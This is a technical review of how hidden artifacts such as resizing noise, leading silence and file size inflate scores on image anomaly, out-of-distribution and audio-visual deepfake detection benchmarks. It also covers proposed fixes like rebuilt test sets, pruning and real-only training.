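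In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps reveal a classifier's reliance on an artifact. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, planting a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of the training images. They confirmed that these models relied on the planted artifact, and trained other models that did not. Four kinds of heatmap could show reliance on the tag when the tag was in the picture and the researchers knew to look for it, but could not reliably show reliance on the blur.

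The heatmaps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For one common method on the dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. Retraining the second model to stop using the tag would have been unnecessary, despite its higher score.

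They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who didn't know about the possible artifacts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Of those who did know, only the group using a concept-based method, which measures how much a prediction depends on a named property such as stripes, rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the artifact is unknown and argues, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective.

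FCDD should avoid some of these false alarms because its heatmap is the score itself, not an estimate made afterwards. It can't help with an artifact that is missing from the inspected images.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, address that case. They assume that a user receives a trained classifier and has only clean images, on which both the predictions and the heatmaps look right. Their method weakens every part of the network that the clean images don't use. It multiplies the output aᵢ of each neuron i by

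cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

where E[aᵢ²] is the neuron's average squared output on the clean images. With λ = 1, a neuron with an average of 9 keeps 90% of its output and one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. A second version applies the same rule to combinations of neurons, because one neuron may respond to both the object and the artifact.

On handwritten digits, where 70% of the training images of "8" had a small mark in the corner, the original classifier lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test image had the mark, and pruning recovered almost all of that loss. On the skin lesions, no method removed the effect of the coloured patches. Only the second version of pruning raised accuracy on fully altered images by more than ten points. Ordinary retraining on clean images hardly changed that accuracy, so keeping an artifact out of the new training images does not stop a network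 from relying on it. No repair helped with a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes. Pruning also worked less well for artifacts that alter the whole image, such as blur.

This method would probably do harm if applied directly to an anomaly detector. The clean images would show good parts, and the neurons that respond to cracks and stains are among those that are inactive on good parts, so the rule would switch them off first. Adding five annotated defects would protect only the neurons that those five activate.

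### What the outline leaves out

Using masks in the loss can have a similar narrowing effect. Liznerski and colleagues took one annotated image of every defect type, and the test images show the same types, so the gain from 0.92 to 0.96 doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar defects. A detector trained with masks of a scratch and a stain may get better at finding those defects but worse at finding dents. Someone could test this by leaving one defect type out of the annotations, retraining, and comparing the results on that type with those of the version without masks. Worse results would mean that the factory gets better maps of known defects but less protection against new ones.

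A mask also shows where a defect is, but not which property makes it a defect. Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD with acorns as the normal class, and the heatmaps were low on green and brown areas and high on a red barn and white snow. An annotator's outline of the barn would have matched the heatmap, although much of the score seems to have come from the barn's colour. Colour was not the whole explanation, since FCDD also flagged a green caterpillar and accepted an acorn on a red background. In a factory, the outline of a scorch mark matches the heatmap whether the detector responds to the burnt texture or only to the darkness. If it responds to the darkness, a dimmer lamp could still cause false alarms on good parts.

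The evidence for a high score may lie away from the spot the heatmap marks, because each heatmap value depends on an area 62 pixels wide. Suppose inspectors always put a chalk arrow 20 pixels to the left of a scratch. The pixel-wise loss penalises a high score on the arrow, but the network could learn to give a high score to the spot 20 pixels to the right of any arrow. The heatmap would then fall on the scratch, but the detector would still miss scratches without an arrow. Narrower receptive fields limit this. They also gave better heatmaps in a comparison of networks without masks, with a pixel AUROC of 0.88 for a width of 53 pixels and 0.75 for a width of 243.

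After such training, a good heatmap is weaker evidence because the loss rewarded the network for producing it. Liznerski and colleagues expect FCDD to be harder to manipulate than detectors with separately computed heatmaps, since its heatmap adds up to the score, but they left the analysis to future work. In the chalk example, the heatmap adds up to the score but still doesn't show the arrow's influence. Wiping off the arrow and photographing the part again would reveal that influence.

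## Rebuilding test images without resizing artifacts

Researchers rebuilt the test images in a popular family of benchmarks because the anomalies contained resizing noise that the normal images lacked. Rebuilding the images removes this noise from the test but doesn't change the detector.

The normal images in these benchmarks come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The anomalies come from other collections, such as ImageNet and LSUN, which shows scenes like bedrooms and churches. Most papers call the task out-of-distribution detection, but it works much like anomaly detection. The ImageNet and LSUN photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's, so they had to be shrunk. The popular shrunken versions date from a 2018 paper by Liang, Li and Srikant, and the shrinking left them speckled, so a detector could correctly flag a bedroom because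 of the speckle alone.

### A score that needs no training

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, showed how little it takes to detect these images. They added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

Their input smoothness score is the gap between an image's total variation and the average over the M training images:

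s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σₘ TV(xₘ)|

Suppose the images are rows of four pixels and the average total variation of the training images is 12. A new row of 10, 12, 15, 16 has a total variation of 4 + 9 + 1 = 14 and scores 2. A speckled row of 10, 16, 9, 17 has a total variation of 149 and scores 137. A flat row of four 12s has a total variation of 0 and scores 12, so unusually smooth images score highly too.

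This score had an AUROC of 95.7 out of 100 on the resized LSUN images and 90.5 on the resized ImageNet images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with different classes, it had an AUROC of only 52.1, close to chance.

Tack's team then built new test sets with the resize function in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and named them LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX). The table shows AUROC on the old and new versions. Two of the detectors are trained to predict how software has rotated or shifted an image, and they do this badly on unfamiliar images. GOAD belongs to the same family. CSI uses contrastive training but treats rotated copies as different images. None of these four uses class labels. The last row shows an ordinary supervised classifier, which flags images it classifies with low confidence.

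| Detector | LSUN, old | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet, old | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotation | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Supervised classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

On the old LSUN images, CSI was the only learned detector in the table that beat the smoothness score, a formula that involves no learning. The other learned detectors scored around 90.

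The learned detectors still worked on the rebuilt sets, so they must also have used something other than the speckle. On LSUN, the four detectors without labels lost between 7 and 12 points and kept the same ranking. CSI's lead over the next best detector grew from 4.7 to 8.7 points, so the old images had obscured a real difference in quality.

The new sets differ from the old ones in more than resizing. The old LSUN set came from LSUN's test images and the new one from its training images, though both cover ten kinds of scene. The ImageNet set changed more, from 200 classes to 26, because Tack and colleagues started from a 30-class subset and dropped four classes, such as ambulances, that overlap with CIFAR-10. The LSUN columns are therefore the better guide to the effect of the noise.

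Rebuilding the test images also doesn't fix the detectors themselves. In a separate experiment, Tack and colleagues trained a plain contrastive detector on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it on altered copies of normal images. Copies with added noise scored as more anomalous than the originals in 74.4% of random pairs, and blurred copies did so in 76.0%, although the content was the same. That detector would react to noise in any photograph, and the rebuilt test sets only keep this reaction from counting as successful detection.

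### The same photographs, shrunk four ways

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) separates resizing from content by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test photographs with four interpolation methods from the image library Pillow. Like the paired private test sets of MVTec AD 2, the resulting sets show the same scenes and differ in one respect.

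All the detectors Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested use supervised classifiers trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes without any anomalies. One detector uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and another uses an "energy" computed from all its raw outputs. The Gram-matrix detector checks whether features inside the network vary together as they did in training. Anchoring, their own method, gives the network a randomly chosen training image, the anchor, together with the difference between the test image and the anchor. If the network's predictions vary a lot from one anchor to another, the test image is probably unfamiliar.

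The table gives the false negative rate on LSUN, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass.

| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| Anchoring | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider nearest-neighbour shrinking the closest match to the old LSUN benchmark. With it, the Gram-matrix detector looks almost perfect. With any of the other three methods, it misses nearly half of the same photographs and performs about as badly as plain confidence scores. Switching from nearest-neighbour to bilinear shrinking raises its false negative rate from 1.8% to 46.2% but lowers its AUROC only from 99.2 to 90.7.

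The ranking of the detectors also changed, unlike in the CSI comparison. Gram matrices beat anchoring on the old benchmark but did worse than it on properly shrunken photographs. Anchoring's false negative rate still roughly doubled, and with classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 it rose from 51.1% to between 72% and 75%.

Tests that changed only the interpolation give the strongest evidence that the artifact inflated published results, at least for detectors built on classifiers. Consistent with this, D2Neighbors and PatchCore detected fewer real defects in the factory case after a switch to antialiased resizing.

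### Why resizing programs disagree

Two programs can both offer "bilinear" resizing and produce very different images. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, traced the difference to the width of the filter, the area over which a program averages source pixels for each new pixel.

When an image shrinks by a factor of eight in each direction, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. Pillow widens its filter in proportion, so all 64 contribute. By default, the versions of OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow that Parmar and colleagues examined kept the filter at a fixed width. A fixed bilinear filter uses only the four closest pixels, so its output resembles nearest-neighbour copying. Other researchers had shown that an attacker can hide a second picture in the few pixels that such a program uses, so that it appears only after shrinking.

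The phrase "PyTorch's resize function" is ambiguous because the function that Tack and colleagues used treats different inputs differently. It resizes ordinary image files with Pillow, which antialiases, but older versions resize PyTorch tensors with a fixed-width filter. Tack and colleagues probably used Pillow, because a fixed-width filter would have left speckle that the smoothness score could detect.

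Parmar and colleagues studied how researchers evaluate image generators by comparing features of generated and real images. They recommend processing all the images with the same antialiased pipeline. They also found that when the real training images are JPEG files, compressing the generated images too can improve the generator's score. Two sets of images therefore measure as more similar when they are processed the same way, whatever the images show.

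### Sorting by content instead of source

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) redesigned the benchmark in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly because of resizing artifacts. Their benchmark, SCOOD, should reward detectors for flagging new kinds of content and tolerating negligible differences in appearance.

The usual benchmarks treat every image from another dataset as an anomaly. SCOOD instead sorts the test images by what they show, as *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains. When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, a cat from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, counts as normal because CIFAR-10 has a cat class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images show CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that recognises the dataset by its noise and flags all 1,000 makes no mistakes under the old labels,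 but it raises 100 false alarms under SCOOD.

This protects against artifacts that nobody has identified, which a better resizing routine can't do. The protection is only partial, because most images from a foreign collection may still be anomalies. In the example, flagging every image in the collection is still right 90% of the time.

Detectors do worse on SCOOD. In Anirudh and Thiagarajan's experiments, the energy score's false negative rate for CIFAR-10 averaged 33.0% on six common test sets and 50.0% on SCOOD. But the two averages came from different networks, and SCOOD includes CIFAR-100, which is hard for every detector, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of artifacts. Anirudh and Thiagarajan note that SCOOD came without an experiment on resizing alone, so they ran one.

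SCOOD also lets detectors train on unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet, one of its test sources. Yang and colleagues' method uses these images and had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 in the comparison, 93.8 against 92.4 for anchoring, which doesn't use them. Some of that advantage could come from learning what Tiny ImageNet files look like. The normal images among the unlabelled ones should limit this, but nobody seems to have measured it.

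### What the rebuilt images may still contain

The smoothness score performs near chance on LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), so this one simple statistic no longer reliably identifies the anomalies. Even on this statistic, though, the LSUN (FIX) images don't exactly match CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images on each side, an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 44.1 on LSUN (FIX) is well below 50. The total variation of these images tends to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than that of CIFAR-10's own test images. Reversing the score would weakly separate the two sets, with an AUROC of 55.9.

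The rebuilt sets can't share CIFAR-10's processing either. CIFAR-10's photographs are also shrunken web images, but the dataset came out in 2009, years before PyTorch existed.

Correct antialiasing can still leave a trace of an image's original size. Suppose one collection holds photographs 256 pixels wide, another holds photographs 1,024 pixels wide, and the grain in both has a standard deviation of 8. The same program shrinks both to 32 pixels wide by averaging blocks of pixels. It averages blocks of 8 by 8 pixels in the first collection, which reduces the standard deviation to 1, and blocks of 32 by 32 pixels in the second, which reduces it to 0.25.

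*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) reports strong evidence of such fingerprints in three large collections of web photographs: YFCC, CC and DataComp. Three kinds of network were trained to tell which collection a photograph came from, using 10,000 training images from each. With every image resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The collections differ in their typical image sizes, and the networks made most of their mistakes where those sizes overlap.

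Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated the effect of resizing by shrinking each photograph to 224 by 224, enlarging it back to its original size and subtracting one version from the other. The resulting residual images contain only what the resizing changed. Networks trained on the residuals alone identified the collection with 88.5% to 89.4% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the photographs themselves.

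In another test, they gave the networks trained on photographs computer-generated textures. Of 1,000 textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a typical size for CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. The textures had no content that could belong to any collection, so the networks must have been using the size or something that varies with it.

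The residuals still contain some image content, because subtracting the resized version leaves the fine detail that shrinking destroyed, including the outlines of objects. They also reveal the original size fairly directly, since a 100-pixel image loses almost nothing when it is enlarged and shrunk back, while a 1,000-pixel image loses a lot when it is shrunk and enlarged back. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to erase the fingerprints by shrinking images to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224. Accuracy fell to 68–72%, still twice the level of guessing, and part of the drop may come from losing useful detail.

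These networks are supervised classifiers trained on labelled examples of every collection, which an anomaly detector never gets. The study therefore doesn't show that anomaly detectors rely on such traces, or that these traces explain any score on LSUN (FIX).

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by distance between their features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. A nearest-neighbour detector also uses distances between features, so a collection's fingerprint may have little influence on it. But a simple classifier trained with labels reached 67% on the same features, so they still contain information about the source, and a detector that weights them differently might respond to it.

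The study shows that resizing every image with the same function doesn't make the sources indistinguishable. Rebuilding LSUN and ImageNet appears to have removed the obvious speckle, but a fainter trace may have replaced it. One way to check is to train a classifier to tell cats from CIFAR-10 apart from cats in shrunken ImageNet images. If it succeeds, the two sources still differ in something other than the kind of object.

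### Which versions recent papers use

Recent practice is mixed. *LoD* (2025) still reports results on a resized LSUN set and on LSUN-Crop, which consists of small pieces cut from the photographs. *TASTE* (2026) uses LSUN as one of its "semantic" test sets, which differ from CIFAR-10 in content, and tests low-level corruptions such as noise separately. If its LSUN images are the speckled ones, the two categories overlap. Readers can't tell from the name LSUN alone which resizing routine produced the images.

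*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests CIFAR-100 detectors on LSUN at 32 by 32 pixels and adds the same corruptions to normal and anomalous images. Blurring both made the network's early layers, which respond to edges and textures, worse at separating CIFAR-100 from LSUN. This drop is consistent with a detector that had been using fine noise, but blur also removes real detail.

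Other papers have moved to different benchmarks. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses SCOOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows OpenOOD, a standard evaluation suite whose CIFAR-10 tests don't include LSUN but do include SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The smoothness score reached an AUROC of 85.9 on SVHN. Photographs of house numbers may be smoother than those of animals and vehicles, which would be a real difference between the images, but a high score on SVHN is still weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

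Cho, Seol and Lee (2021), in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, reported AUROCs of 96.3 on LSUN (FIX) and 96.5 on ImageNet (FIX) for a detector trained with class labels. The rebuilt sets are therefore no longer especially hard, and a small remaining artifact could affect comparisons between the best detectors. Another option is to generate new test images. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, used a generative network to make images that look like the normal ones but show something else, and found that detectors with excellent scores on conventional benchmarks did significantly worse on them. Generated images can contain artifacts of their own, so they need the same checks as resized ones.

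### Building a test set from several sources

Builders who combine images from several sources should start from the original files and use one program to give all the images, normal and anomalous, the same cropping, antialiased resizing, file format and compression. The original sizes should match too, for instance by cutting a 256-pixel piece from a larger photograph before shrinking it. Cutting changes how much of the scene is visible, so it should apply to every source. CIFAR-10 can't be rebuilt this way because it contains only the 32-pixel versions, so a builder would need normal images whose originals still exist.

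Before training any model, the test set's builder should check whether simple measurements, such as total variation, average brightness, average colour and file size, can separate normal from anomalous images. An AUROC far from 50 in either direction is a warning sign of artifacts. The check takes minutes, and total variation would have revealed the speckled LSUN images.

Whether an AUROC differs meaningfully from 50 depends on the size of the test set. The categories of MVTec AD have on average about 31 good and 84 defective test images each, so the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 6 points. A trivial score of 60 in one category could easily be luck, but not if it came from two sets of 10,000 images.

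A high trivial score also doesn't prove that there is an artifact, since a real crack in a smooth tile raises the total variation too. To tell the cases apart, the builder can process the same photographs differently, as in the interpolation test, and see whether the trivial score changes. If it hardly changes, resizing is probably not the cause, although the lighting or the camera still could be. Papers should print the trivial score in the same table as the learned detectors' scores, so that readers can see how much the training added.

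## Trimming silence and training only on real recordings

Simple measurements can expose artifacts in sound as well as in images. In several datasets of real and fake speech, the length of the silence at the start of a recording is a strong clue to whether it is fake. Researchers have tried trimming the silence. They have also tried training only on real recordings and treating deepfakes, in which software has replaced someone's face or voice, as anomalies. Most of the evidence on trimming comes from supervised classifiers, and only the second method produces an anomaly detector.

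### Silence in speech recordings

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset of genuine and synthetic speech. The genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than most of the synthetic ones. Speech synthesisers usually add no silence, because their developers tend to trim it from the training recordings.

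Müller's team trained a small network only on the length of the leading silence. The network had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation set. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The team then trained three larger classifiers on the sound itself, with and without the silence.

| Classifier | Equal error rate, original audio | Equal error rate, trimmed audio |
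|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without the silence, all three did worse than the network given only the length of the silence. In another run, the error rate of an LSTM trained on the original audio rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when Müller and colleagues trimmed only the test recordings. Retraining on trimmed audio therefore reversed about eight points of the increase.

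But the trimmed convolutional network still had an error rate of only 0.7% on the development set, whose fakes come from the same synthesis systems as the training fakes. Most fakes in the evaluation set come from other systems. So the classifier could still recognise fakes from familiar systems, and the silence had mainly helped it detect fakes from unfamiliar ones. Part of the 26.3% is an ordinary failure to generalise, which the artifact had hidden.

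Trimming may also remove real evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser probably can't imitate perfectly. They object only to the uneven lengths of the silences, and suggest adding recordings to balance them as an alternative to trimming.

The result also depends on what counts as silence. A 40-decibel threshold usually means anything quieter than a hundredth of the peak amplitude, and a 30-decibel threshold means anything quieter than about a thirtieth. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming* (2026) remeasured the same data and found that silence features alone gave an error rate of 23.4% at 40 decibels and 18.8% at 30. A recording trimmed at 40 decibels may therefore still begin with a quiet stretch that helps a detector classify it.

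The same classifier did no better than guessing on In-the-Wild, another speech collection, with error rates between 49% and 58%. The typical fake in that collection begins with 0.24 seconds of silence and the typical genuine recording with none, the reverse of the pattern in ASVspoof.

### Silence at the start of deepfake videos

Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning*, found that the fake clips in two widely used video datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, begin with a brief silence. They report that this silence separates real from fake clips almost perfectly.

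According to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), the silence in FakeAVCeleb occurs in every type of manipulation that involves fake audio, and a single voice synthesiser produced all of that audio. Clips that combine a fake face with the original sound should therefore not have the silence.

The table shows AUROC figures that Wei (2026) compiled in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* for two supervised classifiers, on original clips and on clips without the leading silence. Each classifier was tested on the dataset that supplied its training clips. MRDF-CE learns from labelled examples to detect mismatches between sound and picture. The other is a supervised version of Smeu and colleagues' detector.

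| Classifier | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M |
|---|---|---|
| MRDF-CE | 98.2 → 86.2 | 97.8 → 50.1 |
| Supervised version of AVH-Align | 99.2 → 99.2 | 100.0 → 83.1 |

MRDF-CE fell from near-perfect on the original AV-Deepfake1M clips to chance on the trimmed ones. Wei took the scores for the original clips from earlier papers but tested a retrained copy on the trimmed clips, so some of the drop may come from the retraining. The second classifier's score on FakeAVCeleb stayed at 99.2, so it had enough other evidence there, but the result doesn't show what that evidence was.

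### Scoring how well sound and picture match

AVH-Align, Smeu and colleagues' fix, trains only on real videos, so it has no real/fake labels from which to learn a link between silence and fakery. It learns how speech and lip movements normally go together and gives a high anomaly score to clips where they don't. *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Chen and Owens, 2023) had already introduced AVAD, a detector based on the same principle and built from an existing audio-visual synchronisation network.

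AVH-Align uses about 50,000 clips from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of videos of people talking. Software crops the video to a 96×96-pixel square around the mouth, which excludes most of the background. AV-HuBERT, a network that learned the relation between speech and lip movements without labels, turns the sound and the mouth images into features for each frame. Another network then outputs Φᵢⱼ, a score for how well the sound at frame i fits the picture at frame j.

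Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Talking to Singing*, write out the training objective for their own detector, which includes the same kind of alignment term:

L = −(1/F) Σᵢ log [ exp(Φᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Φᵢₖ) ]

F is the number of frames, and k runs over the frames close to i. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the matching frame for a given moment of sound. If the matching frame has Φ = 5 and two neighbours have Φ = 3 each, the probability is about 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Training raises the matching frame's Φ relative to its neighbours'.

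Each frame then gets a score sₜ, which is low when sound and picture match, and a smooth maximum combines the frames:

s = log Σₜ exp(sₜ)

One bad frame can therefore dominate the result. A clip of 100 frames that all score 0 has a total of 4.6, but if one frame scores 6 instead, the total rises to 6.2. This sensitivity suits deepfakes in which someone has altered a single word.

Leading silence can still raise a clip's anomaly score. If the lips are already moving during the silence, the first frames are a mismatch, and the detector should score them highly even though it never learned that fakes begin with silence. Longer clips also look slightly more anomalous, because doubling the number of frames at the same per-frame score adds log 2, or about 0.7, in this formula.

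### Results on trimmed clips

The next table, also from Wei's comparison, shows AUROC on three datasets after trimming. AVLips is a third collection of lip-synchronised fakes. SpeechForensics is another detector trained only on real videos.

| Detector | Training clips | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAD | Real only | 84.7 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| SpeechForensics | Real only | 98.8 | 68.2 | 92.4 |
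| AVH-Align | Real only | 94.6 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| Supervised AVH-Align | AV-Deepfake1M, original | 70.8 | 83.1 | 48.6 |
| Supervised AVH-Align | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed | 94.7 | 99.2 | 87.9 |
| Supervised AVH-Align | FakeAVCeleb, original | 99.2 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Supervised AVH-Align | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | 99.9 | 57.7 | 98.3 |

AVH-Align does well on all three datasets without training on any of their fakes. The supervised classifier trained on the original AV-Deepfake1M clips does much worse on the other two datasets, and performs at chance on AVLips. This supports Smeu and colleagues' argument that supervised training had tied the classifier to one dataset.

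However, the fifth row shows that trimming the training clips repaired most of this damage by itself. The supervised classifier then matched AVH-Align on both unfamiliar datasets and scored far higher on AV-Deepfake1M, where the fakes resembled those it was trained on. For this dataset, real-only training was no longer clearly better once someone had found the silence, but it has the advantage of working without anyone finding the artifact first.

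Trimming did not help the classifier trained on FakeAVCeleb, which still performed poorly on AV-Deepfake1M. Wei also added about 9,500 real clips to that training set, so the last two rows differ in more than the silence. In *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, a follow-up by members of the same team, Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) concluded that none of the features they tested generalised reliably across datasets.

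### Pixelation and singing

Smeu and colleagues claim that aligning the two kinds of features removes the risk of relying on dataset-specific biases. Training only on real recordings does prevent bias from entering through the labels. But the detectors in the factory cases also trained without labelled anomalies, and their anomaly scores still responded to resizing noise.

The training objective allows the same thing here. Suppose pixelation lowers all three values in the earlier example by 4, from 5, 3 and 3 to 1, −1 and −1. The probability stays at 0.79 because it depends only on the differences between the values, so the loss does not discourage the shift. But if the frame's score is −Φᵢᵢ, it rises from −5 to −1, and the clip looks more anomalous even though sound and picture fit as well as before.

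The published tests show that AVH-Align is fragile, but they don't isolate this cause. Liu and colleagues retrained it on real talking videos and tested it on TalkingHeadBench, which contains fakes made by recent diffusion models. Its AUROC was 82.3 on clean clips and averaged 43.2 under blur, JPEG compression, colour inversion, noise, pixelation and resizing. Wei also found steep drops on AV-Deepfake1M, especially under severe pixelation and colour inversion. Both tests appear to alter real and fake clips alike, so the drops could come from hiding evidence of forgery, making real clips look fake, or both. Altering only the real clips, with the threshold fixed, would separate the two effects.

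Real-only training doesn't fully explain the fragility. Liu and colleagues' own detector, T-AVFD, also trains only on real talking videos, but it adds features of the whole face, guided by phrases such as "a real human face" and "a fake human face". Its average fell from 93.0 on clean clips to 84.6 under the same six alterations.

Singing is a harder case because it changes how real voices and faces go together. Liu and colleagues used one generator to make 500 talking and 500 singing videos of the same people, so generator traces could not explain a difference. AVH-Align's AUROC fell from 88.0 on talking to 42.4 on singing, while T-AVFD's fell from 89.3 to 80.0. Retraining AVH-Align on 1,500 real singing clips raised its AUROC on a larger singing dataset from 37.4 to 63.5, but lowered it on the talking clips of AVLips from 84.5 to 52.6. The detector had learned what real singing looks like,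 so it treated talking as abnormal.

The two papers also disagree about clean clips. Wei ran AVH-Align with its published weights on TalkingHeadBench and got an AUROC of 28.5, while Liu and colleagues got 82.3 after retraining. The training clips differed, and the test clips may have too. Wei attributes the low score to the mismatch between sound and picture being less noticeable in these fakes. That would explain a score near 50, but 28.5 means that the detector rated the real clip as more anomalous in about 71% of real-fake pairs. This may be because lips match the sound more closely in modern fakes than in real recordings, or because the real and fake clips were processed differently.

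Wei's own detector trains on real clips and on altered copies in which the face or the sound is a fraction of a second out of sync. This is the audio-visual counterpart of training on synthetic defects, and it has the same risk that the detector learns the marks of the alteration. The detector reached 77.8 on TalkingHeadBench and 89.2 on trimmed AV-Deepfake1M.

### File size

Trimming the silence did not remove every artifact from the two datasets. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) scored each clip by its file size divided by its duration, without opening the video. This score had an AUROC of 91.2 on the validation clips of AV-Deepfake1M and 85.8 on FakeAVCeleb. Fakes tend to take up more storage per second, perhaps because the software that makes them re-saves the video with different settings, though Astrid and Foteinopoulou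 did not establish the cause. On DFDC, a third deepfake dataset, the score did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.0.

On AV-Deepfake1M, then, a number that contains no information about faces or voices scores higher than AVH-Align's 83.5. The test clips differed, since AVH-Align was scored on 10,000 trimmed validation clips. Still, AVH-Align's result alone can't rule out that encoding contributed to it.

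A detector receives only the decoded picture and sound, not the file size. Astrid and Foteinopoulou leave it to future work to determine whether the different processing produces traces there. If it does, it could also explain some of the supervised results. The relation between size, duration and label carries over between the two datasets, and a simple classifier fitted to it on AV-Deepfake1M had an AUROC of about 85 on FakeAVCeleb. The supervised AVH-Align trained on trimmed clips may have transferred so well partly because both datasets share this artifact.

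The origin of the clips is a more direct worry for the real-only detector. FakeAVCeleb's real videos come from VoxCeleb2, which also supplied AVH-Align's training clips. The real test clips therefore resemble the training clips in every respect, including compression, while the fakes have been processed and saved again. A detector that reacted only to unfamiliar processing could do well, as the smoothness score did on the speckled LSUN photographs. The detector's features come from a small mouth crop and were made for lip reading, so they probably discard much of this difference. As with image generators, passing unaltered real clips through the fakes' software would show how much of it remains.
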